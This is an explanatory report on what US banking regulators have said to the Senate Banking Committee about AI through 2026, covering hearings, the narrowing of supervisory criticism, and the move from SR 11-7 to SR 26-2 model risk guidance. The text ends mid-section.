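# What US banking regulators have told the Senate Banking Committee and the public about artificial intelligence

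## Who supervises American banks and how much their statements count

Three federal agencies supervise banks in the United States: the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the Federal Reserve (the Fed, which is the central bank) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). Their examiners inspect banks' finances, systems and management, and their leaders answer for that work to Congress, including the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs (the Senate Banking Committee). Those leaders have said a good deal about artificial intelligence, both in hearings and elsewhere. How much a remark matters to a bank depends on who made it, in what capacity and in what form.

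The regulators use "AI" for at least three technologies. In machine learning, software learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by hand. A bank might use it to compute a credit score from the repayment records of past borrowers. Generative AI produces content such as text, code or images, including first drafts of letters to customers. Agentic AI takes a series of actions towards a goal with limited human direction, such as receiving a company's invoices, checking the balance and making the payments.

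A comment about one kind of AI may not apply to another. In May 2024 Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, told the Senate committee that banks had generally been prudent with machine learning, but that generative AI pilots were multiplying at some of the larger banks (written version in *Statement of Michael J. Hsu*, 2024). In *AI, Fintechs, and Banks* (2025), Michael Barr, a member of the Fed's governing board, said generative AI is awkward for banks because it can answer the same question differently on different days, while banking decisions have to be explainable and replicable. An agent that reads customer data and authorizes transactions also attracts attackers.

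### Which agency supervises which bank

A bank's federal supervisor depends largely on its charter. The OCC, a bureau of the Treasury, charters and supervises national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks. According to Hsu, these numbered more than 1,000 in 2024 and held over $15 trillion, or nearly 65 percent of the assets in US commercial banks. State-chartered banks may choose to join the Federal Reserve System. The Fed is the federal supervisor of those that join, and the FDIC supervises the rest. The FDIC also supervises state savings associations, industrial loan companies and the insured state-licensed branches of foreign banks, and it insures deposits at banks that the other two agencies supervise.

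The Fed also supervises the holding companies that own banks, which causes some overlap. For example, the Fed supervises JPMorgan Chase & Co., the parent company, while the OCC supervises its main bank. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires the Fed to rely as far as it can on the bank supervisor's examinations. In *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, Guynn and Williams (2026), who head the Fed's supervision staff, told examiners that preferring to do an examination differently does not justify repeating it. So the OCC's examiners are the most likely to look at an AI system inside a large national bank, regardless of what the Fed's leaders may have said about such systems.

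### The officials

Most of the important statements come from eight people. Several of them changed posts, so readers need the date of a statement to know what authority the speaker had.

| Official | Agency | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Jerome Powell | Fed | Chair, February 2018 to May 2026; governor since |
| Michael Barr | Fed | Vice chair for supervision, July 2022 to February 2025; governor since |
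| Michelle Bowman | Fed | Governor since 2018; vice chair for supervision since June 2025 |
| Michael Hsu | OCC | Acting comptroller, May 2021 to February 2025 |
| Jonathan Gould | OCC | Comptroller since July 2025 |
| Jelena McWilliams | FDIC | Chairman, June 2018 to February 2022 |
| Martin Gruenberg | FDIC | Chairman, 2012 to 2018; acting chairman from February 2022, then chairman, January 2023 to January 2025 |
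| Travis Hill | FDIC | Acting chairman from January 2025; chairman by February 2026 |

Kevin Warsh now chairs the Fed. The Senate confirmed Warsh by 54 votes to 45, according to Quartz (2026), just before Powell's term as chair ended on May 15, 2026. That day, the Federal Reserve (2026) announced that the Board had made Powell chair pro tempore until Warsh took the oath. Warsh took office on May 22 for a term that runs to May 21, 2030 (Federal Reserve's *Kevin Warsh takes oath of office as chairman* (2026)). Powell stayed on as a governor, Deseret News (2026) reported, so anything Powell has said about banks since then is the view of one Board member.

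The most important Fed post for bank supervision is the vice chair for supervision, who sets the priorities that Fed examiners follow. Bowman still held the post on December 1, 2026, when she testified before the House Financial Services Committee, the Senate Banking Committee's counterpart (Bowman 2026, *Testimony by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on supervision and regulation*).

### What the Senate committee can make them do

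The committee drafts banking law. It can also summon these officials, question them in public, send them written questions afterwards and, if necessary, issue a subpoena. It holds the hearings on nominees for the top posts, which gives senators some leverage over them, though less once they take office. Senators did not have this leverage over Hsu, who ran the OCC for nearly four years as acting comptroller without a Senate vote.

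The committee cannot direct an examiner, rewrite supervisory guidance or order an agency to adopt a rule, though Congress as a whole can do those things by passing a law. The committee also cannot threaten the three agencies with a smaller budget, because they fund themselves from fees, insurance premiums and investment income. Witnesses can also decline to answer. According to the committee's Democrats, Warsh refused at a hearing on July 15, 2026, to tell Senator Elizabeth Warren who had paid more than $100 million to facilitate the sale of his holdings shortly before he took office (Senate Banking Committee's *In Exchange with Warren, Warsh Refuses to Disclose Who Paid Him* (2026)).

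That exchange took place at a monetary policy hearing, which is separate from the oversight hearing of bank supervisors. The Fed chair testifies alone, in principle twice a year, to present a report on interest rates, employment and prices; the Senate Banking Committee's *Hearings* lists only the July hearing for 2026. Senators may ask about anything, but their questions about AI mostly concern its economic effects. Warsh "sought to evade" questions on subjects including AI's effect on inflation, according to ABC News' *Fed chair Warsh sidesteps Senate questions on inflation, AI, contact with Trump* (2026). Even a full answer would not have given banks guidance on how to run a credit model.

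Bank supervisors account for their work at oversight hearings. National Mortgage News' *Bank prudential regulators Senate testimony* explains that the law requires the Fed's vice chair for supervision to appear, and that the heads of the OCC, the FDIC and the credit union regulator usually come too. The requirement has not guaranteed a hearing. In December 2025, American Banker's *Bank regulators testify in House* (2025) noted that the Senate committee had held none that year and that the last was in May 2024. Democrats pressed the chairman, Tim Scott, to schedule one, and it took place on February 26, 2026, 21 months after the previous one. In that time the OCC and the FDIC changed leaders, the Fed changed its vice chair for supervision, and generative AI changed greatly. The chairman controls the calendar, so the Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterms may affect when hearings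 are held. PYMNTS's *Warren Poised to Lead Senate Banking as FinTechs Weigh Launch Risks* (2026) expects Warren to take the chair.

### From statute to speech

In descending order of force, the regulators and Congress can speak to banks through:

1. A statute, which Congress passes and which binds banks and agencies alike.
2. A rule, which an agency adopts under a statute, normally after public comment, and which also has the force of law.
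3. Supervisory guidance, a published statement of what supervisors regard as sound practice. It does not bind banks, though a prudent bank will assume that its examiner has read it.
4. Written testimony, which an agency's leader prepares in advance and submits to Congress.
5. A spoken answer at a hearing, which is official but unrehearsed, and often evasive.
6. A speech, which may commit nobody but the speaker.

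This order reflects legal force, not usefulness. A bank breaks no rule by ignoring a speech, but a speech is often the fullest account of what a regulator thinks, and much more careful than an answer given as a senator's five minutes of questioning run out.

Two disclaimers show how the fourth kind of statement differs from the last. The cover page of Hsu's 2024 testimony says that the views in it are the OCC's and not necessarily the President's. The reason for this wording is a statute, 12 U.S.C. 250, which bars other parts of the government from requiring advance review of the banking agencies' testimony if it includes such a statement. The testimony therefore commits the OCC but not the White House. Barr's speech of April 2025 does not commit the Fed, because its first footnote says that the views are "my own" and not necessarily those of his colleagues there. Barr, who had by then stepped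 down as vice chair for supervision, used the speech to urge regulators to review and update their standards on model risk (the harm that can follow from relying on a faulty or misused model). No bank had to change anything as a result, and the 2011 guidance he was referring to stayed in force for another year.

The distinction between personal and official views is not always clear. *Statement by Michelle W. Bowman* (Bowman, 2026), the written testimony for the February hearing, has no such disclaimer and discusses "my priorities" at length. Because Bowman heads the Fed's supervision, her personal priorities tend to become instructions to examiners, as happened with supervisory criticism.

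### Supervisory criticism and its narrowing

Banks take nonbinding guidance seriously mainly because an examiner can follow a visit with a supervisory criticism, a formal finding that the bank must correct something. The most common form is the "matter requiring attention", or MRA. The Fed also has a more urgent version, the "matter requiring immediate attention". If the problem is serious enough, the agency can take enforcement action, such as ordering the bank to stop a practice or fining it. Supervisory criticisms are normally confidential, so outsiders cannot count how many have concerned AI.

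Between October 2025 and August 2026 all three agencies made such criticism harder to issue. The Fed moved first, with an internal memo. In *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, Aiken and Williams (2025) told staff to prioritize deficiencies that could materially affect a bank's financial condition, rather than shortcomings of procedure or documentation, and restricted "horizontal reviews", in which examiners compare how several large banks handle the same thing. In April 2026 Guynn and Williams replaced it with a memo that set a test. Staff may now issue an MRA on safety grounds only where a deficiency has done significant financial harm or would, if left alone, create "a significant probability of significant harm". An enforcement action for an unsafe or unsound practice requires an "abnormal" probability of "abnormal" harm, or actual harm on that scale. Guynn and Williams wrote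 that a loss would clearly count as significant if, for example, it left the bank less than well capitalized or drained a significant amount of cash within a short time. A bank that finds its own deficiency and promptly starts to fix it will presumptively receive only a nonbinding "supervisory observation".

The OCC and the FDIC set a similar standard in a more durable form, a joint rule. They proposed it in October 2025, received 36 comments and adopted the final version on August 27, 2026, with effect from November 2 (Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026) gives the dates). To issue an MRA under the rule, the agencies must find either an actual violation of a banking or banking-related law or conduct that departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. Such conduct must also have materially harmed the bank's financial condition,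 or be reasonably expected to harm it or to put the deposit insurance fund at material risk. To call a practice "unsafe or unsound", a phrase that the underlying statute leaves undefined, the agencies must show that such harm is *likely* or has already happened. The rule also abolishes the FDIC's separate category of "matters requiring board attention" (Morgan Lewis, 2026).

The Fed did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, as Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026) observes. The two routes illustrate the ranking above. The Fed's staff replaced their first memo within six months, and the vice chair for supervision can grant exceptions to its replacement. The rule binds the OCC and the FDIC, and a future comptroller who wants to reverse it will ordinarily need another round of public comment.

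When the Fed published its first memo, Bowman said the approach was "not about narrowing our focus" but about sharpening it (Federal Reserve (2025)). She told the Senate in February 2026 that the material risks examiners look for include non-financial ones where these threaten safety and soundness, and that the Fed's toolkit was not being reduced. The OCC, however, acknowledged in its bulletin to banks, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), that the new standard "narrows the scope of practices" that can support an MRA. The texts support the OCC's account. An examiner who finds weak controls but cannot connect them to material financial harm or a broken law can no longer require a repair, and can only offer an observation that the bank is free to ignore.

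The change directly affects how examiners supervise AI, because much of what they would want to see is documentation and testing. Suppose a bank runs a machine-learning credit model that nobody has independently checked. Before, an examiner could have written an MRA about the missing check. Now the examiner has to argue that the gap could reasonably be expected to materially harm the bank's finances, which is hard to do before the model has failed. The examiner must also show that the conduct is contrary to *generally accepted* standards. This may be even harder for generative and agentic systems, which are so new that few standards for them are generally accepted. Some commenters asked the agencies to clarify how the phrase applies to emerging risks and novel activities. The agencies declined to write a list and left the question to examiners' judgment (OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound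 Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026)).

Opponents of the rule had argued more generally that poor procedures are an early sign of financial trouble, and that a supervisor who waits until harm is likely will often act too late. The OCC and FDIC replied that commenters had not demonstrated this link and that the agencies' own supervisory experience contradicted it. They added that the test for an MRA is looser than the test for enforcement, and that the larger, more complex and riskier the bank, the smaller the harm that counts as material. The agencies also addressed the objection that the rule looks at banks one at a time and misses dangers to the whole system. They said such dangers "are not the focus" of these powers, but that they expected attention to each bank's largest financial risks to strengthen the system too.

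## What the regulators have told the Senate Banking Committee about AI

The bank regulators have told the Senate Banking Committee little about AI. The committee held hearings on AI in September 2023 and June 2026, but no bank supervisor testified at either. Supervisors did testify at oversight hearings in November 2023, May 2024 and February 2026, where the OCC's leaders said a few sentences about AI. Summaries of the 2023 and 2026 oversight hearings mention no questions about AI. Senators pressed the Fed's new chair on AI in July 2026, but their questions were about jobs.

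The written statements are the best evidence of an agency's position. Written replies to senators' follow-up questions are published with the official transcript, sometimes long after the hearing. For example, the Senate Banking Committee's *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*, the record of its September 2023 hearing, came out in 2025. Most other accounts of the questioning come from reporters and trade associations, who choose what interests their readers.

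### The September 2023 hearing on AI

Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who then chaired the committee, wanted at least the same rules to apply to AI in finance as to the rest of the financial system. Brown said Congress should write new rules where the existing ones fell short and require rigorous testing of AI models before firms use them. One of Brown's worries was lending, where models that judge creditworthiness can reproduce the past exclusion of Black and Latino borrowers. This bias is hard to remove when even the developers cannot explain a model's decisions.

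Mike Rounds, the South Dakota Republican who stood in for Tim Scott that day, thought that much financial regulation already covered AI because it governs outcomes regardless of the technology used. He asked financial regulators to let Congress act and to "resist the urge to over-regulate". But he said that lending algorithms cannot exist in a black box and that human control is necessary. The two parties therefore agreed that AI should be explainable, but not on who should require it.

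No bank regulator was there to respond. The witnesses were Melissa Koide, a former Treasury official who runs FinRegLab, a nonprofit that tests new financial technology; Daniel Gorfine, a former chief innovation officer at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission; and Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan.

Koide's evidence was the most relevant to what an examiner would have to judge. FinRegLab had evaluated commercial and open-source tools for managing model risk, telling rejected applicants the reasons, and checking for unlawful discrimination, all of which lenders must do. Some techniques reliably identified the factors that most affected a model's predictions, even when the model was complex. None suited every case, and the results depended on how well the people involved understood the model and its data. Automated methods also produced alternative models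 with smaller disparities between demographic groups than traditional methods did, so the bias that worried Brown depends at least partly on which model a lender picks.

Koide was more cautious about generative AI. Financial firms were mostly testing it internally, to draft reports and write code, and many doubted they could make it explainable enough to satisfy regulators. Koide also pointed out that model risk expectations do not apply equally to all lenders, and that some people in the field wanted to extend basic ones to nonbank firms.

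### Hsu's two statements

The supervisors appeared eight weeks later, on November 14, 2023. The OCC's written statement included three sentences on AI (Hsu, 2023). It said that the industry was showing considerable interest in AI, that banks had so far approached "machine learning and AI cautiously", and that the potential benefits and risks were both significant. The OCC expected banks to manage those risks appropriately. Hsu's spoken remarks on AI were almost the same, but he said banks should *continue* to manage the risks appropriately, which implied that they already did (Hsu, 2023).

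Michael Barr of the Fed and Martin Gruenberg of the FDIC testified beside Hsu. According to SIFMA's *Senate BHUA Hearing* (2023), a summary by the securities industry's trade association, Barr talked about the soundness of the banks and a proposal to change how much capital the largest ones must hold. Gruenberg talked about inflation, interest rates and the resilience of large regional banks. The senators asked mostly about the capital proposal and allegations of sexual harassment at the FDIC. The summary includes no remarks about AI, but it leaves out those Hsu made, so it doesn't show that Barr, Gruenberg and the senators ignored the subject.

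At the next oversight hearing, on May 16, 2024, the passage on AI grew from three sentences to five. Hsu (2024) repeated the November reassurance but limited it to machine learning, when it had previously covered AI as well, and added the caveat that generative AI pilots were growing at larger banks. This time Hsu also warned that AI can perpetuate and worsen the bias and discrimination in the data it uses, and that criminals can use it for fraud. The OCC now expected banks to handle AI in keeping with "safety, soundness, and fairness", and Hsu's remedy for bias was "appropriate oversight and governance of the models they use".

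Elsewhere in the statement, Hsu listed AI among the activities that require expertise and economies of scale, which many community banks may lack. Small banks might therefore be unable to adopt generative AI at all, which is a separate concern from the risk that large banks might adopt it too fast.

The change between the two statements is real but hard to measure. Hsu did not say how many pilots there were, which banks ran them or what they were for, and he called only for governance that the 2011 guidance already expected of banks. Both passages on AI were also shorter than the passages around them. In November 2023 Hsu spent four paragraphs on the financial risks of climate change, about which the agencies had just issued principles for large banks. Agencies use much of their testimony to report their recent actions, and Hsu cited no OCC action on AI in either statement.

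The May hearing also gave Hsu little chance to elaborate. Its official subject was "Accountability and Financial Stability", according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of U.S. Financial Regulators* (2024). But the real estate finance group CREFC reported in *Banking Regulators on the Hill* (2024) that most of that week's testimony in the two chambers concerned Gruenberg and an investigation that had found pervasive harassment and misconduct at the FDIC.

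### The February 2026 hearing

When the supervisors returned in February 2026, Gould (2026) used the word "AI" once in the OCC's written statement. He said the OCC would help banks "embrace new technologies like AI", make sure the opportunities were open to every bank that wanted them and not just "a privileged few", and modernize its own operations along similar lines. His only qualification was that banks should adopt new technologies in a safe and sound manner. He did not mention bias or AI-enabled fraud, the two dangers Hsu had named on the OCC's behalf. He gave considerably more space to failings inside the OCC, including an email breach that took nearly two years to find and stop.

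Bowman (2026) did not mention AI, although innovation was a theme of the Fed's statement. Bowman said the Fed had rescinded several policies "intended to hinder innovation" and was working on capital and liquidity rules for issuers of stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. Bowman also said that supervisors must keep improving how they oversee the risks of innovation. That could apply to AI, but all of Bowman's examples were digital assets.

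The FDIC's statement, the longest of the three, did not mention AI either. The closest Hill (2026) came in *Update from the Prudential Regulators* was a reference to the "prudent adoption of innovative and transformative technologies". Hill discussed payment fraud at some length and called it a significant and growing concern, but did not repeat Hsu's warning that AI was making fraud easier. Hill also described a joint request for information (a public call for comment) that the agencies had issued in June 2025. It covered check, wire and instant payment fraud, and its topics included education, data sharing and the Fed's own fraud-prevention tools.

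Two of Hill's other announcements still matter for AI. The FDIC was cutting the documentation in its examinations of banks' information technology. More importantly, it had stopped looking for "disparate impact" in fair lending examinations. Under that legal theory, a lender can be liable for a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended it. The theory suits machine learning because a credit model that isn't given an applicant's race can still learn from data that correlates with race. FDIC examiners still enforce the fair lending laws in other ways, but they have given up one of the main ways of catching the problem that Hsu described in 2024. The evening before the hearing, Elizabeth Warren and other Democrats on the committee wrote to the regulators about disparate impact, National Mortgage News reported.

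According to American Banker's *Comptroller Gould minimizes leading bank concerns in hearing*, senators instead spent the nearly three-hour hearing asking about stablecoins, deposit insurance, the cost of collecting customers' citizenship details and a bank charter for World Liberty Financial, a crypto firm partly owned by President Trump and his family. None of the 13 posts in National Mortgage News's live coverage concerns AI. The reporters may have missed a brief exchange about AI, as SIFMA missed Hsu's remarks in 2023, but probably not a long one.

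### How much to read into the silence

Witnesses mostly address the subject of the hearing, so the testimony does not show whether the Fed and the FDIC thought AI important. Scott had called this hearing, titled "Rightsizing Regulation to Promote American Opportunity", to discuss lighter regulation (Senate Banking Committee, *Update from the Prudential Regulators*, 2026). His own emphasis was on "debanking", the closing of customers' accounts for political or religious reasons (Senate Banking Committee, *Chairman Scott Highlights End of Debanking, Calls for Balanced Bank Regulation*, 2026).

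The FDIC discussed AI when a House subcommittee's invitation called for it. On March 26, 2026, a month after Hill's appearance, the subcommittee, which has AI in its name, held a hearing on how regulators keep pace with technology. The FDIC's witness was Billingsley (2026), its director of risk management supervision. According to InsuranceNewsNet's text of *Innovation at the Speed of Markets*, the FDIC considers it essential to let banks adopt technologies such as AI while expecting them to manage the risks. This position is not detailed, but it is more than Hill gave the Senate.

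Bowman's silence is even weaker evidence of what the Fed was doing. In April 2026 the Fed replaced SR 11-7, its 2011 guidance on model risk, with SR 26-2. Revising such guidance normally takes months, so the work was presumably under way when Bowman testified. Her silence did, however, leave senators without an obvious opening to ask about the new guidance before it came out.

Still, the subject of the hearing does not explain everything, since Hill also discussed branch applications, the design of the FDIC's digital signs and the agency's workplace culture. The agencies also tend to reuse their testimony. Meade observed in *FRB, FDIC, OCC and NCUA Testify at Congressional Oversight Hearings* that the supervisors told the House and Senate committees much the same thing in the same week in November 2023. Such testimony is closer to a general progress report than to an answer tailored to one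 committee. Most likely, the Fed and the FDIC had views on AI in February 2026 but no finished work on it that they wanted credit for.

A House hearing on June 4, 2026, suggests that what regulators discuss depends heavily on who questions them. Bowman, Gould and Hill testified again, this time before the Financial Services Committee, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, asked them about Mythos, an AI model made by Anthropic. He said that Mythos had already found more than 10,000 serious security flaws in trusted software. He suspected that the largest banks were getting early access to it and could repair their systems, while smaller banks with their own software could not. He wanted the government to define a standard set of financial software that it would defend, and to warn banks using anything else that they would have lower priority.

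The regulators largely declined to disclose which banks had access, according to American Banker's *Bank prudential regulators House testimony* (2026). Gould said that a "cyber moat", real or perceived, around the very largest banks was a concern, and that the OCC needed to focus on the suppliers that serve smaller ones. In February he had wanted small banks to share in the benefits of AI, and he was now also concerned with protecting them from its dangers.

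Foster's other question was about bank runs. Foster said customers took about 40 hours to drain Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, and that the run might have taken 40 minutes or 40 seconds if AI agents had been managing their money with instructions to move it at the first sign of trouble. Foster told the regulators that they were not ready for this and should come up with a plan. American Banker reported no reply, and its other posts on the hearing were about topics such as mergers, private credit and gasoline prices. So AI was a minor topic in the House as well, but one well-prepared member got the regulators to say more about AI and cybersecurity than they had in their written statements to the Senate in February.

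### The June 2026 hearing on AI

A week later, on June 11, the Senate committee held its second hearing on AI, again with no bank supervisor among the witnesses. The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses: Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association; David Feith of the Hudson Institute and Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, both think tanks; and Sarah Myers West of AI Now, a research group critical of the industry.

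Three days earlier, Warren had written to Scott to complain that key witnesses were missing from the list. She asked for another hearing with Trump administration officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Among her reasons, she argued that Bessent's deregulation was leaving banks more vulnerable to AI-enabled cyberattacks, and that the president's new executive order let AI companies choose whether to submit their models for review. Bessent also heads the Financial Stability Oversight Council, the body of regulators that watches for threats to the whole financial system, and Warren wanted an account of the risks from AI companies' borrowing. She did not ask for Bowman, Gould or Hill, who supervise the banks.

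Scott's opening remarks, which the committee published as *Chairman Scott Leads AI Hearing Focused on Affordability, American Innovation* (2026), did not address the complaint, but they help to explain the choice of witnesses. Scott said the hearing was about whether AI could make life cheaper and better, for example by saving a family money on a mortgage or protecting an older person from fraud. He said such benefits would come from entrepreneurs, workers and small businesses, and would "not come from government bureaucracy". He acknowledged that AI brings risks and wanted major ones reduced, but said senators should ask whether any regulation they consider would make it harder for a community bank to lend or a family to get credit. The hearing was meant to build on members' private discussions by letting them question experts.

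Warren warned at the hearing that AI companies' debts could hurt banks, a risk separate from banks' own use of AI. AI companies are borrowing heavily to build data centers, partly from private credit funds, which make loans outside the banking system. Those funds borrow from banks. If AI companies cannot repay, Warren argued, the losses could pass through the funds to giant banks and set off a crash like the one in 2008. Asked what a collapse would mean for families with no money in AI, Myers West predicted layoffs, damage to pensions and "a potential credit freeze". The exchange appears in the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026).

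How likely this is depends largely on how much banks have lent to the funds, which the regulators are better placed to find out than any of the four witnesses. The week before, Bowman had told the House that lending to private credit was a "very small proportion" of banks' total lending. American Banker did not connect that answer with AI. Bowman also said that the Fed could not see clearly where the money went and had started collecting data from banks to find out. The small proportion is somewhat reassuring about the size of the danger, but it would be more so if the Fed knew where the loans ended up.

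### The Fed chair on jobs and prices

Senators pressed a regulator on AI at a monetary policy hearing on July 15, 2026. Such hearings stem from the Full Employment and Balanced Growth Act of 1978, which is named in the title of the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight on the Monetary Policy Report to Congress* (2024). Because the hearing was about monetary policy, AI came up as a force in the economy rather than as something that banks buy and examiners inspect.

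The immediate subject was a task force on productivity and jobs, one of five that Kevin Warsh had recently created. It is meant to assess the economic effects of AI and other new technologies, and has three members: Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist; Asha Sharma, a Microsoft executive who runs Xbox; and Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at Anthropic. Tina Smith, a Minnesota Democrat, pointed out that Andreessen had made billions from AI and that Sharma had recently overseen thousands of layoffs. She asked who would represent workers, and whether people likely to get richer from AI could credibly judge its effects on everyone else.

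Warsh called it a fair question but rejected the criticism. He said that the three were among the smartest people he knew, that Jones had studied how technology affects labor markets, and that the group would hear from workers and employers. His main point was that the group's advice would not bind the Fed, because he and 18 colleagues would make the decisions. "We haven't outsourced this decision to three people," he said, adding that the Fed had outsourced only some of the thinking about a "massive technology shock". His reply addresses who decides, but not Smith's worry about whose views the Fed would hear first. Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, pursued the same point, and Warsh committed to keeping the Fed's focus on Main Street. FedScoop's *Fed won't outsource AI decisions to task force helmed by tech titans* (2026) reports these exchanges in detail, and no senator in them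 asked Warsh how the Fed supervises the AI that banks use.

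## Model risk guidance and whether it fits AI

Banks already had a standard for governing models when Hsu told senators in 2024 that good model governance was the remedy for biased AI. The Fed and the OCC had jointly issued guidance on model risk, which the Fed calls SR 11-7, in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. The guidance stayed in force until April 2026, so regulators took it for granted in most of what they said about banks' AI before then.

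### How SR 11-7 worked

Under SR 11-7, a model was a quantitative method, system or approach that applies statistical, economic or financial theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. That covers formulas for pricing bonds and for predicting which borrowers will default. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the cover letter to SR 11-7, told banks to watch for harm from decisions based on models that are "incorrect or misused". Even an accurate model can do damage if it is used for the wrong purpose. For instance, a score built on the records of credit card customers may be a poor guide to lending to farmers.

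The main protection was "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough influence to get it changed. This rules out colleagues who helped build the model and consultants whose reports nobody in charge will read.

Much of the reviewing happens in validation, which had three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness.** Reviewers ask whether the design makes sense. They examine the theory, the assumptions, the choice of data and the developers' own tests.
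- **Ongoing monitoring.** They check that the model still works as intended when products, customers or markets change.
- **Outcomes analysis.** They compare the model's estimates with what actually happened, such as predicted defaults with real ones.

### Where machine learning strains the guidance

A traditional credit model might be an equation with a dozen variables, and a reviewer can question each of them. A machine-learning model may combine hundreds in ways that no developer chose, which makes its conceptual soundness hard to judge. Greenfield (2022), who oversaw the OCC's policy on operational risk, gave the agency's view to a House task force in *Statement of Kevin Greenfield*. He said that managers who cannot explain an AI tool's results may be unable to challenge it credibly or confirm that it suits its purpose. But he also said that many of the AI tools in use would count as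 models under the 2011 guidance, and that its key principles applied to them.

Monitoring is harder if a model keeps learning from new data. The version making decisions may soon differ from the one reviewers approved, and an annual review, the minimum under SR 11-7, could come many versions too late. A bank can freeze the model between reviews and lose some of the benefit of continued learning, or it can test every update, but then it also has to validate the updating process.

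Outcomes analysis works better for opaque models, because a bank can check whether a prediction came true without knowing how the model made it. But a loan can take years to default, and a model that keeps updating will have changed by then. A lender also never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Good average accuracy can hide poor treatment of one group. Greenfield warned that a biased credit model could perpetuate discrimination unnoticed until the pattern was well established and customers had been harmed.

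Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, raised the same danger in a speech on fair housing in July 2023. He said AI could extend credit to people whom conventional scores overlook, but that opaque models could also repeat or amplify the discrimination in their data. SR 11-7 was little help with this because it mainly addressed models that are wrong or misused, and a model can predict defaults accurately and still put Black applicants at an unjustified disadvantage. Fair lending law deals with discrimination separately.

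Vendors' secrecy makes these problems worse. A bank that buys a model may never see its code, training data or method. Under SR 11-7, the bank could instead vary the inputs to see how the output responds, or compare the product with other models. These techniques also work on machine learning, but a small bank with no specialists will have to take a lot on trust. Greenfield wanted banks to obtain documentation of a vendor's models, agree on limits to the use of data and look for independent assessments. The agencies' separate guidance on third-party risk covers such arrangements more fully.

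### The 2021 request for information

The agencies knew about these difficulties before Greenfield testified. In March 2021 the Fed, the OCC and the FDIC, together with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the National Credit Union Administration, issued a request for information on financial institutions' use of AI. They asked how firms handle models they cannot fully explain, manage models that update themselves, and avoid overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training data that do not hold elsewhere. They also asked about cybersecurity, vendors, the obstacles facing smaller institutions, and testing for lending discrimination.

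*Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models*, a Risk.net article, reported that some in the industry feared the exercise would lead to new rules and hold back promising models. In their comments, banks' trade associations mostly argued that existing law and guidance were flexible enough. Consumer and civil rights groups wanted the agencies to do more about discrimination, including treating it as a form of model risk and expecting lenders to look for less discriminatory models. FinRegLab later found that automated methods can produce such models, which suggests that this request was practical.

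In the five years after the request, the agencies issued no joint rule or joint guidance on AI, which was largely what the banks wanted. The OCC discussed AI in an August 2021 handbook booklet on model risk, but the booklet was for examiners and was based on the 2011 principles. In 2022, Greenfield described the request as a way to gather views.

### What SR 26-2 changed

On April 17, 2026, the three banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the new version reflects 15 years of supervisory experience, feedback from industry and advances in modeling.

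| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that produce quantitative estimates | Only *complex* ones; simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them do not count |
| What counts as model risk | Adverse consequences, including financial loss | Adverse *financial* consequences |
| Which banks | All those the Fed supervised, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
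| How often to review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| AI | Not mentioned | Generative and agentic AI are out of scope; other AI models are in |

The $30 billion threshold excludes most banks from the guidance. According to Greenfield, the vast majority of the 1,109 banks that the OCC supervised in 2022 had less than $1 billion in assets, and a little over 60 had more than $10 billion. But the guidance may still be relevant to a smaller bank that uses many complex models or has moved beyond traditional community banking.

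The agencies did the opposite of what the civil rights groups had requested in 2021 when they added the word "financial" to the definition. A discriminatory credit score harms the applicant, but it now counts as a model risk only if it also costs somebody money, for example when the bank loses a lawsuit. The OCC also withdrew its 2021 handbook booklet and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models, which included an appendix on compliance issues (OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026)). Banks must still obey the fair lending laws, but they have less guidance on how those laws apply to models.

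In other respects, SR 26-2 suits machine learning better than its predecessor did. When a model's theoretical construction is hard to evaluate, reviewers may instead use measures of interpretability or compare the model with others. This is a sensible way to handle opaque models, because a bank can show that it understands how a model behaves even without a theory of why. In urgent cases, a bank may also use a model before validating it if the bank pays more attention to the model's limitations and sets suitable controls.

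The agencies also promised that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Rules they adopted in 2021 already kept examiners from criticizing a bank merely for departing from guidance, so this is a smaller change than it appears. In a footnote, the agencies kept their power to act on violations of law, and on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The OCC and FDIC's November rule, however, has made it harder to show that a practice is unsafe or unsound.

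Banks welcomed the new guidance. Rob Nichols, head of the American Bankers Association, said the old guidance predated developments such as generative AI and had caused "a great deal of regulatory uncertainty", according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). But the agencies excluded generative and agentic models from the new guidance because they considered them "novel and rapidly evolving" (footnote 3).

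### Three cases under the new definition

A machine learning model that a large bank uses to score loan applicants clearly falls under SR 26-2. The score is a quantitative estimate, the method is complex and statistical, and the system neither generates content nor acts by itself. The bank therefore has good reason to validate the model, monitor it and compare its predictions with actual defaults. If a bank with $5 billion in assets bought the same score from a vendor, the guidance would probably not apply, even though the applicants would face the same risk of a bad decision.

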